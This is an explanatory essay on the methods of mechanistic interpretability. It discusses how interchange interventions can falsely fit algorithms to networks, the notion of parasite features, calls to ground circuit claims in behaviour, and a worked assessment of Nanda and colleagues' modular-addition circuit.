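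Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the mapping, almost any algorithm fits a network. Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input. A flexible enough mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, by looking up the input, working out what value the algorithm's variable would have, and presenting that value as a coordinate. After the swap, it can select whatever pattern makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

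The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about them, and that every layer can lead to every possible output. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. Text inputs can be listed, and Sutter and colleagues argue that the other assumptions are reasonable in practice.

They also trained such mappings on Pythia models, using the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in a single variable. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two largest learned the task. But with a flexible mapping, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly even before training, when their weights were still random. When the mapping was restricted to linear functions, the algorithm fitted the largest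 model almost perfectly only once that model was fully trained.

One reply is that the proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that the mapping would work on new inputs. In a different experiment, one algorithm never fitted better than about 50%, which they attribute to their mapping's limited capacity. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. This seems right, but new sentences of the same type aren't a hard enough test, because the perfect scores on random models came from sentences that the researchers had held back from training.

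Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. This excludes the worst cases, but it also misses any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that this restriction isn't completely safe either. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are", and that "the man" and "the woman" both have a value of −0.5 along it.

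A researcher can choose a direction halfway between these two and swap the model's position along it. The two starting points are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", where the second number controls the verb. Moving the first to the same position along the diagonal as the second adds 1 to both numbers:

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The verb changes from "is" to "are", so the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, which it never does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in real models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing interchange tests is necessary but not sufficient for an implementation claim.

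In the imagined case, changing the gender neuron alone would expose the mistake, because the verb would stay the same. The researchers admit that it is hard to define what makes two directions independent in real networks. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had answered an earlier, similar criticism by arguing that such directions can still help to predict and control a model. That would make the method useful, but a parasite feature is still a false description of how the model normally chooses its verbs.

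### Connecting the part to the behaviour

Vilas and colleagues want researchers to connect four levels of description instead of relying on one kind of test. Their example is recalling facts:

1. The problem: given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", supply the missing attribute.
2. The algorithm: raise the scores of words associated with the subject, the relation and the two together, combine the scores, and choose the highest.
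3. The basic operations: use a memory in which one pattern detects "France" and a paired pattern supplies associated words.
4. The parts: show which neurons or attention heads carry out these operations.

Each level limits what researchers can say at the others. Vilas and colleagues suspect that Hase's result was surprising because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produces a fact, so researchers may have misdescribed what the middle layers do. They also ask for severe tests, which a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were wrong. Researchers can check how severe a test a method provides by using it on a system whose design they already know. Editing was not a severe test for truthfulness, because random heads passed too.

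*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) focuses more on the first level, discussing claims that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. An internal state for "the client is innocent" could affect what the lawyer says whether the lawyer believes it or only accepts it. To tell belief from acceptance, we would have to observe behaviour in many situations and see whether the state changes with the evidence or with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training, instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation it can see.

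They take their argument from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who wanted experiments on neural circuits to begin with careful studies of behaviour. One of the paper's examples is a type of fish that senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered its whole body. By watching the fish catch prey, they learned that whole-body signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

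Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic research can produce important results, but they don't think it is even the largest part of the answer. Their argument is most persuasive for labels like "deception", where people dispute what counts as an example, and less persuasive for labels like "adds two numbers". It is compatible with running interventions across many situations, which would probably be better than studying either behaviour or mechanisms alone.

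Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic about what mechanisms can show. They argue that internal evidence supports three kinds of understanding in language models. A model has the first if one feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. For instance, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest activations were all for the bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge. The second kind is keeping track of facts about the world, as Othello-GPT does with the state of the board. The third is replacing memorized cases with a general principle.

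These tests clearly improve on looking at activity alone. But showing that a feature is sensitive, specific and causally effective doesn't show that it carries out a particular step, so the tests support only a causal claim about the bridge feature. The evidence for the third kind of understanding is stronger and comes from a circuit for addition.

### Grading a circuit for clock arithmetic

The small network that adds by turning around a circle is a one-layer transformer, which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They concluded that it combines the positions of the two numbers using trigonometric identities, then gives every possible answer c a score. For a circle with frequency k, the score is:

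cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

On a circle with frequency 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbour 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. On a circle with frequency 28, for example, 12 scores only 0.01, but 9 scores 0.998. The network combines five frequencies, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

The label is not in doubt, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, the network does nothing else, and its accuracy on sums it hadn't seen in training rose to nearly 100%. The causal evidence is also good. At various points in training, Nanda and colleagues removed the circuit to see how well the network did by memorization, then removed everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. This showed when the circuit became more effective than memorization.

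They also identified the steps and the parts of the network that carry them out, which most studies of circuits in large models don't achieve. The middle step most needs checking. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023 that some small networks trained on the same kind of task also place numbers on circles but combine them by a different method, so finding circles isn't enough to identify the algorithm. Interchange interventions can test the account's predictions, though. For example, replacing the circle positions for 55 with those for 60 should change the answer from 13 to 18.

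This evidence supports the claim that the circuit as a whole implements the capability in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. It supports only a weaker claim about a single neuron in the circuit, because the account describes what many neurons do together. The conclusion doesn't transfer to larger models that also represent numbers on circles. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence from GPT-J supports a causal claim about how the model represents the sum, but doesn't establish how the model adds.
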